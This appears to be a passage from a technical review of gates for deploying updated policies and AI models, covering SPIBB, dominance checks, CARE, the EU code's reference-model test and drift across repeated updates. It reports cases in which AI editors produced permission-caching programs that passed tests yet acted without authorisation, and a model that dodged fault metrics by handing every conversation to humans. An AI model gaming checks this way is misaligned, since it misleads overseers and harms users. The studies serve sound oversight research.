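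The guarantee assumes that the environment will not change after the incumbent collected the records. It also treats the incumbent's return as a known number, although the experiments used an estimate. If that estimate is too low, a candidate can pass and still be worse than the incumbent. The 5 per cent limit applies to each update separately. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's limit for a series of k updates from twice the error rate to k times that rate.

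Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, used the bootstrap version at 90 per cent confidence to decide when a simulated car should adopt a newly learned driving policy. The return was the sum of scores for efficiency, comfort, risk and collisions. In two emergency scenarios, the final policy's return was 44.7 and 108.2 per cent higher than that of a policy trained by a standard method without this check. Its return was also much higher than a rule-based driver's, with better efficiency and a lower collision penalty. But it scored worse on comfort and on risk, which measured how close the car came to other vehicles, so it would not have dominated the rule-based driver if all four scores had to be no worse.

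### Copying the incumbent where records are scarce

The high-confidence gate accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead builds a candidate that differs from the incumbent only where the records support a change. Its method, SPIBB, has four steps.

1. Count the records for each state-action pair, meaning each action in each state.
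2. Mark every pair with fewer than N records as uncertain.
3. Build a model of the environment from the records, estimating how often each action leads to each next state and what reward it earns.
4. Find the policy with the highest return in that model, among those that take every uncertain action exactly as often as the incumbent does.

The table shows one step of the search, for a single state with four actions, using an example from the paper.

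| Action | Estimated value | Enough records | Incumbent's probability | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but SPIBB leaves its probability at 0.2 because too few records support the estimate. Actions 2 and 3 have enough records, so SPIBB gives their combined probability of 0.7 to action 3, the better of the two. A relaxed version is also allowed to take uncertain actions less often than the incumbent does, so it drops action 1. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) calls this version a heuristic because it has no safety guarantee, although it usually did better than the original in Laroche and colleagues' experiments.

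For the original version, let J be a policy's expected return from the start of an episode. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(candidate) ≥ J(incumbent) − ζ,

where

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)] − G.

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, V is the largest possible size of a return, and G is the improvement that the model predicts. (The paper's main text prints the logarithm outside the square root, but the proof puts it inside.)

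The first part of ζ allows for errors in the model. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many records. The factor 1/(1 − γ) accounts for small errors adding up over a long episode. The logarithm grows with the number of states and actions because the model has to be accurate for all the well-recorded pairs at once. Subtracting G credits the candidate with its predicted improvement, and if G is larger than the first part, the guarantee is of a real gain. Raising N reduces the allowance for error, but it also leaves the candidate less room to differ from the incumbent, which tends to reduce G.

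In practice the allowance is usually very large. One of the paper's experiments used a five-by-five grid with four actions, γ = 0.95 and returns that could not exceed 1. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first part of ζ is about 128, so the formula guarantees nothing. Reducing that part to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of each pair. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) calls the data needed for a tight guarantee "prohibitively large", and its experiments use thresholds of only 3 to 7 records.

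The evidence for SPIBB is therefore mostly experimental. In the grid task, the incumbent's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records and measured the average result and the worst 1 per cent. Ordinary learning, which relies on the estimated model everywhere, beat the incumbent on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even with large sets of records. The incumbent had taken some actions so rarely that the records contained only one or two examples, and a lucky outcome could make a bad action look good. SPIBB's worst runs were no worse than the incumbent, except with low values of N and only ten episodes of data.

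How much SPIBB helped depended on the incumbent. In randomly generated environments with a very good incumbent, only the two SPIBB versions stayed safe, allowing for a small loss, in the worst 1 per cent of runs. With a poor incumbent, ordinary learning did better on small sets of records because SPIBB kept copying a bad policy.

Laroche and colleagues also adapted SPIBB to neural networks and tested it on a simulated helicopter. The helicopter's position and speed vary continuously, so the same state almost never recurs. They therefore replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar states were in the records. Ordinary deep learning did worse than the incumbent on average. SPIBB improved the average with any N of at least 1, and the worst tenth of runs with N of at least 8. The guarantee does not cover this version, because the proof requires exact counts over a finite number of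 states.

Later methods need less data. *More for Less* (2023) derives tighter bounds, and its best version began to beat the incumbent in a grid task with about half as many records as SPIBB needed. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) pools records from states that share an unknown probability, such as the chance of slipping on any square of an icy grid. This reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in two of the paper's tasks.

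Pooling also made the worst results worse, because one wrong estimate affected many states. In three tasks, some runs produced a policy that did worse than the incumbent. Engelen and colleagues point out that these losses were all within the permitted loss, ζ. But ζ was about 2,895 in a simulated taxi task and 41 in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors. Raising N from 200 to 1,000 reduced ζ in rock-paper-scissors to 19 and made the losses smaller.

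*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to deep learning by keeping each new policy close to the current one. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, its method matched or beat strong alternatives. But the method collects new data by running each updated policy, so it can't be used when running the candidate is too dangerous.

### Comparing both policies under every plausible model

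If evaluators are uncertain about the incumbent's return as well as the candidate's, they could require the candidate's worst plausible return to be at least as high as the incumbent's best. This is safe but can reject a candidate that is certain to be better. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give an example in which both policies reach a state whose outcome is unknown. Depending on that outcome, the incumbent's return would be +10 or −10. The candidate acts the same way in that state but earns 1 more beforehand, so its return would be +11 or −9. The test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the candidate, although the candidate is better by 1 either way.

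Petrik and colleagues avoid this by evaluating both policies under the same model. They first define a set of plausible models, whose probabilities all lie within the statistical error of the records. They then look for the policy π that maximises

min over plausible models M of [J(π, M) − J(incumbent, M)].

This quantity is the robust baseline regret with its sign reversed. The incumbent scores zero against itself, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true environment is in the plausible set, the chosen policy can't have a lower expected return than the incumbent. The comparison is a dominance check that uses plausible models instead of test cases, and it closely resembles Wald's comparison of decision rules across all possible states of the world.

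The best policy may have to choose at random. In another of the paper's examples, one action gains 1 over the incumbent under the first model and nothing under the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a coin toss gains 0.5 on average under each model.

Finding the best policy exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general problem. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that treats the effects of the incumbent's own actions as known exactly. In a grid task based on customers using a website, the approximation reliably improved on the incumbent even with few records, while trusting the estimated model could produce a much worse policy. The approximation also did best in most tests of trading electricity with a battery, although those results were averages over only five runs.

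Laroche and colleagues object that the approximation fails if the incumbent takes every action at least occasionally. The effects of every action then count as known, and the method becomes ordinary learning with no protection. A further safety test could restore the guarantee, but it rejected every candidate in their experiments.

### Better on average or better in every state

High-confidence policy improvement, SPIBB and robust baseline regret all protect the expected return, which averages over everything that might happen in an episode, so a candidate can pass and still be worse than the incumbent in some states. Suppose 90 per cent of a chatbot's requests are routine and 10 per cent concern self-harm, and the incumbent's value is 0.95 for both. A candidate with values of 0.98 for routine requests and 0.80 for self-harm has an expected return of 0.962, which is above 0.95, so it passes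 with enough data. Comparing the policies under every plausible model would not help, because the candidate could have the higher average in all of them.

A stronger definition of improvement requires

V_candidate(s) ≥ V_incumbent(s) for every state s,

where V is the value of a state under each policy. SPIBB achieves this inside its estimated model, because each step of its search leaves every state's value there the same or higher. In the real environment, its theorem covers only the return from the start of an episode.

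The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, offers a way to check the stronger condition. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then letting the incumbent make every later decision. If

Σₐ P_candidate(a | s) × Q(s, a) ≥ V_incumbent(s) for every state s,

where P is the probability of each action, then the candidate's value is no lower than the incumbent's in any state. In states where the candidate copies the incumbent exactly, the two sides are equal and evaluators need no evidence. They only have to test the states where it behaves differently. Because the incumbent makes all the later decisions, each record needs a weight for one decision instead of a whole episode.

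The candidate passes if a lower confidence bound on the gain is at least zero in every changed state. As with categories, evaluators don't need to correct for multiple tests unless they also use these records to choose which changes to keep. Allowing even a small loss in each state can be risky, because losses of up to m per state can add up to m/(1 − γ) over an episode, or 20m when γ is 0.95.

For this test, each changed state needs enough records of its own, and the recorded state has to include everything that affects what happens next. The test can also reject a good candidate whose changes work only in combination, because it assumes that the incumbent takes over after the first change.

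Galesloot and colleagues protect individual states differently. SPIBB assumes the incumbent is safe, so they add a shield that removes dangerous actions from both the incumbent and the candidate. The shield allows an action only if some policy could still keep the chance of failure below a fixed limit afterwards, even under the worst plausible probabilities. Evaluators must know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

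In the largest test, a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of runs with the shield had higher returns than the average run without it, whatever the amount of data. But the shield sets an absolute limit on risk instead of comparing the candidate with the incumbent. If the limit is 20 per cent, as in three of the four tests, a candidate could raise the risk in some state from 1 to 15 per cent and the shield would not have to prevent it.

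## Deciding what to deploy

Once the results are in, evaluators usually choose between the candidate and the incumbent. But sometimes there is too little evidence to judge the candidate, and sometimes neither policy is safe enough. The gate should cover all of these cases.

### Five verdicts

| Verdict | What the results show | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Dominates | No loss on any item and a gain on at least one | Deploy the candidate |
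| No worse within the margin | Any loss is smaller than the margin on every item | Deploy if there is a proven gain or another benefit, such as lower cost; otherwise keep the incumbent |
| Incomparable | A gain on some items and a loss beyond the margin on others | Apply a rule chosen in advance |
| Worse | A loss beyond the margin on at least one item and no gain | Keep the incumbent |
| Too little evidence | No clear loss, but on at least one item the loss could exceed the margin | Keep the incumbent, then test more or discard the candidate |

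These actions make sense only if the incumbent is safe enough to keep. Even a candidate that passes can go to a small share of users first.

When scores are noisy, evaluators will be able to prove exact dominance for few candidates, because ruling out any loss on an item takes strong evidence of a gain there, and exact dominance requires this on every item. Most successful candidates will instead be shown to be no worse than the deployed policy within a margin. The team also has to consider later updates when setting that margin.

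An inconclusive result is easy to mistake for an incomparable one. In the chatbot example, 200 self-harm prompts were too few to tell whether the loss exceeded the 2-point margin. If 2,000 prompts gave the same proportions, the lower confidence limit on the loss would be just above 2 points, so the policies would be incomparable.

More testing is expensive when every trial is a real task. The robot system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* therefore limits each candidate controller to a window of 25 trials. A planning model tries the candidate first and falls back on the incumbent or on scripted movements if the candidate fails. If the candidate acted in fewer than five trials, the system calls it "starved" and discards it. Otherwise, the candidate must meet three conditions:

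- the robot's success rate in the window is no more than 10 points below its recent rate with the incumbent,
- for each skill added by an earlier update, the share of calls that run to completion is no more than 10 points lower, and
- a language model that reviews the logs confirms that the candidate can perform the skills it was trained for.

An unreadable answer from the reviewer counts as a veto, but a skill with fewer than five calls can't block adoption. A candidate could therefore lose a rarely used skill without anyone noticing.

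The 10-point margins apply to the measured rates, with no allowance for chance. If both controllers had a 70 per cent success rate, the standard error of the difference would be about 12 points. An equally good candidate would fail the first condition about a fifth of the time, and one truly 10 points worse would pass it about half the time.

In simulation, the system rejected 5 of 12 candidates. None was starved, so the experiment did not test that rule. The robot later succeeded on 73.8 per cent of held-out trials, compared with 64.8 per cent when the controller never changed and 65.8 per cent when it was retrained on a fixed schedule and every new version was deployed. The full system also chose when to train, so the improvement can't be attributed to the gate alone. Rejecting candidates did not stop progress, because the system adopted the next candidate on three of the four tasks where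 it rejected the first.

During the window, the planning model also writes notes on what went wrong, such as advice not to use the learned controller for grasping. If the candidate is rejected and the incumbent returns, that advice may be wrong, so the system marks it as unverified.

### When each policy is better somewhere

Suppose further testing confirms the chatbot results. On 1,000 prompts, the candidate gives 50 fewer unsafe responses about fraud and violence but 6 more about self-harm. The company has four options.

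It can reject the candidate and ask for one without the regression. Until a new candidate arrives, the incumbent will keep giving 44 more unsafe responses per 1,000 prompts like those in the test than the rejected candidate would.

The developer can weigh the gains against the losses and publish the weights so that other people can challenge them. The candidate is better overall if an unsafe response about self-harm counts for less than about 8 times (50/6) as much as one about fraud or violence. This break-even weight depends on the mix of prompts. In the test, a fifth of the prompts concerned self-harm. If the share in real use were 5 per cent, the break-even weight would be about 40. A decision to ship because the update "looks better overall" also implies a weight, but one that nobody has stated.

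A deployment rule can give some categories a veto, so that a regression in any of them blocks the candidate. If self-harm has a veto, the candidate fails. If only violence had one, the candidate would move on to a comparison of totals and pass. Vetoes suit grave or irreversible harms, but each one makes it easier for a small regression to block a large improvement, so a long list of them amounts to strict dominance.

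Finally, it can send self-harm prompts to the incumbent and the rest to the candidate, using each policy in the categories where that policy tested better. On the test set, this combination would give 60 unsafe responses, compared with 110 for the incumbent and 66 for the candidate, and would be no worse than the incumbent in any category.

The combination depends on a classifier that recognises self-harm prompts. Each one it sends to the candidate by mistake has an 8 per cent chance of an unsafe response instead of 5 per cent. Sending a fraud prompt to the incumbent by mistake is less serious, because it only loses the improvement. Conversations can also change subject halfway through. The combination is a new policy chosen from the test results, so it needs its own check on fresh cases.

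### For and against strict dominance

The main argument for strict dominance is that it prevents gains for some people from hiding losses for others. If the company looked only at the total, it would report an improvement even though people who write about self-harm would get worse answers. Under strict dominance, evaluators also don't have to agree on how many fraud failures equal one self-harm failure. And a team under pressure to release has less room to argue, because no gain elsewhere can excuse a regression.

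But keeping the incumbent also harms people. The strict rule rejects driving candidate B because it does worse at roadworks, even though its losses are much lower on the other five cases. The rule would reject B even if its loss at roadworks were 1.1, against the incumbent's 1. Meanwhile, the incumbent's weaker handling of pedestrians and ambulances hurts people, and a list of regressions would not include those harms.

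When neither policy dominates the other, the strict dominance rule also favours whichever is already running, even if nobody would choose it when starting afresh. If B had been in use first, the check would have rejected the current policy, which is worse than B on five cases out of six.

Strict dominance can also discourage thorough testing, because a team that adds more test cases will find more regressions and release less often.

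These objections are strongest when the regression is small and the gain is large. A margin allows trivial losses, and a veto can protect the few categories where no gain elsewhere would justify a loss. Strict dominance is still useful as a first screen, because a candidate that passes needs little debate. If a candidate fails, a named person must accept or refuse the trade-off in writing.

### CARE's stated criterion and its gate

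A team's stated criterion can be stricter than the gate it uses. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe how the food-delivery service Keeta trained its own customer-service model to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They define successful replacement separately for every operating context c, meaning a particular set of written procedures, tools and prompts:

Q(new, c) ≥ Q(GPT-5.4, c) − δ

H(new, c) ≤ H(GPT-5.4, c)

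K(new) < K(GPT-5.4).

A new policy passes the dominance check if its quality of service, Q, is at most a margin δ below the deployed policy's, its rate of serious violations such as prohibited actions, H, is no higher, and its cost per conversation, K, is lower.

Jiang and colleagues present this as the goal of the whole project, not as the test for each update. An update has to pass a different gate, which starts with a combined score:

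S = ½ × [A + (100 − B)].

A is the percentage of 559 simulated cases that the model handles correctly. B is the percentage in which reviewers, mostly AI models, confirm a fault somewhere in the conversation. A new version must score at least as high as the version it replaces. It then serves some real customers alongside GPT-5.4, and a person must approve it. Jiang and colleagues chose a combined score so that a large gain on one measure could outweigh a small loss on the other.

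| Version | Cases handled correctly, A (%) | Faulty conversations, B (%) | Combined score, S | Customer satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.80 | 4.60 | 96.10 | – |
| V0 | 93.00 | 6.42 | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 93.12 | 4.35 | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.58 | 4.72 | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.30 | 4.47 | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.17 | 4.11 | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.10 | 1.97 | 96.07 | +1.73 |

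Every update raised the combined score, but three of the five made one of its two parts worse. V2's loss was about two cases and V4's was about one, so both may be noise. V5 handled about six fewer cases correctly than V4 but had faults in twelve fewer conversations.

A strict check on A and B would have blocked V5 and the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues trained four candidates from V4 with different settings, and all four had fewer faulty conversations than V4 but also handled fewer cases correctly. The combined score ruled out two of them, and the higher-scoring of the other two became V5. Its score is probably slightly too high because it was chosen using the same 559 cases.

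The combined score also revealed a useless candidate. A model trained by another method learned to hand conversations to human staff at the first turn. It had faults in only 1.88 per cent of conversations, fewer than V5, but handled just 15.1 per cent of cases correctly, so its combined score was 56.61.

The score rose from V0 to V1 while the customer satisfaction gap with GPT-5.4 widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points. Ratings were sparse in the early periods, so the widening may be noise. The promotion rule sets no numerical threshold for the online comparison, and V1, V2 and V3 each became the starting point for the next version despite trailing GPT-5.4. Jiang and colleagues say the last two versions reached parity because neither difference was statistically significant, but that is weaker evidence than passing a non-inferiority test.

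The outcome is mixed by the project's own criterion. V5's rate of faulty conversations was less than half of GPT-5.4's, and fully replacing GPT-5.4 cut the cost per order by 70.5 per cent. But the share of simulated cases handled correctly was 2.7 points lower for V5, so on that measure it meets the quality condition only if δ is at least 2.7 points. The definition also requires V5 to do as well in every context, which can't be established from simulated cases that cover only the company's current procedures.

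### "Similarly safe or safer" in the EU code

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a comparison between models determines which safety duties apply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The safety and security chapter, reproduced in English in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models. Under this chapter, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

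For each risk, a company may compare its model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 or have passed the code's full risk assessment. The company must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

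The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The company does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks of general abilities and of abilities relevant to the risk, "within a negligible margin of error".
3. The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

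The code gives no figure for the negligible margin. It allows companies to ignore small increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk, but also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information.

A model that passes is exempt from several duties.

| Duty | When the exemption applies |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model for the risk | The model passes for that risk |
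| Give outside evaluators free access after release to study the risk | The model passes for that risk |
| Update the safety report at least every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | The model passes for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the model's safety report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The model is similarly safe or safer |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework, where needed to assess or reduce risk | All the company's models are similarly safe or safer |

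The company must still justify the comparison in its report to the EU's AI Office.

Like a dominance check, the test requires every score to be no worse than the reference's, but a lower score counts as better because the benchmarks measure what a model can do. A new flagship model will usually fail, even with much better safeguards, because it scores higher on general abilities. The test is better suited to smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model. It doesn't require any improvement, so an exact copy of the reference would pass.

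Models released before the code can serve as references without the full assessment, which is a weakness. If a reference loses its status, the company has six months to find another or take on all the duties the newer model was exempt from.

### When the incumbent fails

Keeping the incumbent policy is a safe default only if that policy is still safe. It may exceed an absolute limit, as the incumbent in the driving example does, or new tests may expose an old fault. A rule change may also make previously correct behaviour incorrect.

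*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* studied these situations with small programs that must check for permission before they act. Language models repeatedly edited the programs to make them use fewer resources. A program counted as unsafe if it took any unauthorised action. To count as fully correct, it had to avoid unauthorised actions and complete all the permitted work, so a program that refused everything did not count as repaired.

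A common edit was to store the result of a permission check and reuse it until the user's access token changed. This saved money and passed every test. The experimenters then introduced permissions that depended on someone else's grant. Revoking that grant left the user's token unchanged, so the edited programs kept acting without permission. The original program, which checked permission every time, remained correct.

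The researchers compared two ways of choosing which stored program to run, using 48 histories of repeated editing. Choosing by scores from before the change kept unsafe programs in 22 histories, even after 100 edits, although each of the 22 contained a correct alternative. In one of them, the chosen program had a stored score of 0.108 but scored zero on the current tests, and two correct programs were already in storage. Choosing by scores on the current tests gave a fully correct program in all 48 histories.

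GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the unsafe programs in all 22 histories, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs more often failed to complete permitted work. The problem is not specific to one model, since relying on old scores also kept unsafe programs in 12 of 24 histories when Sonnet was the editor in a similar test with Casbin, a real access-control library. Evaluators can avoid this by recording which rules and tests each score is based on and rechecking stored versions when either changes.

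Rechecking has to cover the program that will run. In another experiment, rechecking only the program that new edits start from left 132 of 432 deployed versions unsafe. Rechecking before deployment left none unsafe on the same tests.

A failure can also persist when the rules stay the same and the tests detect it. Many systems keep the incumbent if no candidate passes, even if the incumbent also failed. The study gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet the same 42 failed programs to repair, with two attempts each. In 14 cases, both attempts failed. Keeping the incumbent left all 14 programs unsafe, and restoring the original program made all 14 safe.

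The study's experiments covered five possible fallbacks, meaning what runs when no new candidate passes.

| Fallback | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent | Known failures kept running. In one experiment, 346 versions were unsafe after full testing began, and each was an unchanged copy of the one before. |
| Restore the latest version that passed the old tests | After a rule change, 20 of 72 such versions were unsafe and 15 had other errors. |
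| Restore the original version | It was correct in all 72 of those histories, but a different rule change made the original and every other stored version fail. |
| Restore a version that passes the current tests | All 288 final programs in the main experiment were fully correct. |
| Pause until a version passes | There were no unauthorised actions during the pause, but no work was done either. |

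The 346 unsafe versions came from only nine starting programs, and a weaker editing model, Qwen3 Coder, produced all but one of them. They show how a failure persists but are poor evidence of how often this happens.

When a new rule made every stored version fail, 23 of 24 histories had a correct repair after one round of editing, and the last had one after two. During the extra round in that last history, keeping the incumbent meant running a program known to be unsafe, while pausing meant running nothing. Both approaches ended with a correct program, so comparing only the final results would not have shown this difference.

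Recovery also depended on which program the models edited. After six rounds of repair by the original editing models, 14 of 42 programs were still unsafe when the models kept editing the failed version, compared with one when they went back to the original program. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet left at most one unsafe program either way.

Restoring only versions that passed current tests still allowed useful savings. The final programs cost 43.5 per cent less to run than the originals. The saving was 60.9 per cent when the system tested less at first and kept failed incumbents, but only 193 of those 288 programs were fully correct. These figures exclude the cost of testing, which exceeded the savings when each version handled only one batch of work. With 100 batches per version, the total cost was still 35 per cent lower than with the originals.

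The researchers tried new combinations of events on the programs chosen after 100 edits. Six of the 48 programs chosen by current tests were unsafe, compared with 24 of those chosen by old scores. The experiments also assumed that the tests were correct and that the first program was safe. Both assumptions may be false in a real deployment.

Pausing also means different things for different policies. A program that moves files can simply stop. But if operators switch off a failing content filter, every request gets through, so they would have to pause the service behind it. A car can't safely stop suddenly on a motorway, so its fallback might be to move slowly to the hard shoulder. Evaluators should test that manoeuvre before it is needed.

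## Repeating the check over many updates

When a candidate passes, it becomes the incumbent for the next check. After many updates, the deployed policy can be much worse than the original even though every candidate passed. Small losses that each check allowed may have added up, or developers may have reused the same test cases until their candidates performed better on those cases than in real use.

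### How permitted losses add up

Exact dominance carries over from one update to the next. If version 1 weakly dominates version 0, and version 2 weakly dominates version 1, then on every test case

L(version 2, x) ≤ L(version 1, x) ≤ L(version 0, x),

so version 2 also weakly dominates version 0. The argument works for any number of updates, but only if the cases and scores stay the same throughout. If evaluators change the cases or the grader halfway, they have to run the old versions again.

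If each update may raise the loss by up to a margin m, the check guarantees only that the loss after t updates is no higher than the original loss plus t × m. A policy that starts at 95 per cent safe and loses the full 2-point margin in each of ten updates ends at 75 per cent safe, with five times as many unsafe responses. A relative margin has a similar effect. If each version must keep at least 98 per cent of the previous version's score, twenty updates can leave 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, of the original score.

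A non-inferiority test slows this decline because a candidate that is worse by the full margin rarely passes, but candidates with smaller losses pass more often. In the earlier example with 500 shared cases and a 2-point margin, a candidate that is truly 1 point worse passes the test for a single category almost half the time. A team that kept submitting such candidates could lose 20 points in just over 40 attempts.

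If candidates are as likely to be better as worse, a gate tends to raise performance because it accepts more of the better ones. Performance could decline when candidates tend to be slightly worse on the measure in question, for example because each is meant to be cheaper or faster than the last.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the decline that can occur when each new treatment only has to be no worse than the one before, within a margin. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed letting manufacturers agree on a protocol in advance and then deploy updates without a separate review of each one.

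In their simulations, a manufacturer proposes a new version at every time step. The measures are sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. One version is an acceptable replacement for another if it is at most 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one. Feng and colleagues compared six approval rules:

- **Blind** approves every version.
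- **Fixed** keeps the first version for good.
- **Reset** tests each candidate against the latest approved version, at the 5 per cent level.
- **Baseline** tests each candidate against the first version, also at the 5 per cent level.
- **BAC** tests each candidate against every version approved so far.
- **BABR** makes the same comparisons as BAC but can test less strictly after a real improvement.

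BAC, short for "bad approval count", keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 steps. An approval is bad if the new version is an unacceptable replacement for any version approved before it. BAC treats the 0.2 as a budget. Each candidate's tests use part of it, and that part becomes available again once the tests leave the window. BABR adds to the budget whenever a version proves strictly better than the last benchmark, meaning no worse on either measure and better on one.

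The table gives results from two of the simulations. Specificity was almost the same as sensitivity in both. Each count is the highest average number of bad approvals in any window.

| Rule | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Steady decline: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | – | – | 71.1% | 15.00 |
| Fixed | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 0 |
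| Reset | 71.5% | 1.18 | 80.1% | 0.02 |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 0.06 | 74.9% | 6.30 |
| BAC | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% | 0 |
| BABR | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% | 0 |

In the first simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between candidates. Every candidate was within the 5-point margin, but each pair of updates left both measures lower. Reset approved about nine updates, and both measures fell by about 7 points, more than the margin allows for a single update.

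In the second, candidates improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Baseline did badly because it compared candidates only with the first version, which was so weak that almost any candidate could beat it. It approved about 42 updates and repeatedly lost earlier gains. BAC and BABR avoided these losses, as well as the drift that can occur when candidates are compared only with the latest version.

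The caution built into BAC and Reset delays good updates. When every candidate was 4 points better than the approved version, all the rules that allowed updates finished at about 80 per cent sensitivity, but average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3 per cent under BAC, 77.1 per cent under Reset and 79.0 per cent under Blind.

The error limits also depend on fairly stable conditions. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing, BAC ended at 63.3 per cent sensitivity, compared with 77.3 per cent for never updating. Errors can still build up because the limit applies to a window, so an expected 0.2 bad approvals every 15 steps adds up to two over 150. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule.

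### Medical devices cleared by comparison

The United States has decades of experience with chains of comparisons between medical devices. Under the FDA's 510(k) process, a manufacturer can sell a new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market, known as the predicate. The manufacturer rarely needs a clinical trial, and the predicate may have reached the market through the same process. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes how small differences can accumulate until a new device no longer resembles the one backed by scientific evidence.

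One such chain led to the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal artificial hip made by DePuy. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced it back through 95 devices and more than five decades to the McKee-Farrar, Ring and Sivash hips, which all date from before 1976. Long before the FDA cleared the ASR XL in 2008, manufacturers had discontinued all three because patients so often needed repeat surgery, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 per cent of ASR XL hips needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

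Gradual drift explains only part of this failure. The ASR XL combined three features that had each appeared in earlier devices, but never together. Comparing it with the original hips at the start of the chain would not have helped, because those hips had poor records and a fixed reference protects patients only if it is safe.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) found long chains of predicates in another class of device. Meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 had a median of 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Of the 74 whose predicates were known, 12 descended from meshes that had since been recalled for flaws in their design or materials. A new mesh does not necessarily share the flaw of a recalled ancestor, but the process did not require a clinical trial to check.

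Medical AI now goes through the same process. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found that 159 of the 168 machine-learning devices authorised in 2024 used the 510(k) route. Their predicates had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years, so these chains can grow quickly. Only 28 of the 168 came with a plan for future changes that the FDA had approved in advance, the kind of protocol Feng and colleagues studied.

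### A fixed floor and a growing pool of solved cases

Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *ESCROW*, describe a system that limits drift in an AI agent at the bank BMO. The agent audits documents that people submit with mortgage applications, and its policy is a set of written procedures. In each maintenance run, a language model proposes a series of rewrites to fix recent errors. A rewrite can go forward only if, in every category c,

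pass rate in c ≥ 0.95 × the starting version's pass rate in c.

Every rewrite in a run is compared with the starting version, the one in place when the run began. If each rewrite instead had to reach only 95 per cent of the previous version's level, ten rewrites could lower the floor to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of its original level.

ESCROW also keeps a pool of the cases that earlier runs solved. Each check covers the current cases plus a sample, half as large, from the pool. To build the sample, ESCROW gives priority to cases that depend on the procedures being rewritten, then adds a random selection from each category. The check excludes any pool cases included in the instructions for the rewrite.

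Sampling cases by procedure keeps the check from losing power as the pool grows. If a rewrite breaks a share α of the cases that depend on a procedure, a sample of n such cases will include at least one broken case with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. For example, if the rewrite breaks 10 per cent of them, a sample of 20 will include a broken case 88 per cent of the time. The rewrite can still pass the gate when a broken case is found, because the gate lets each category's pass rate fall by up to 5 per cent.

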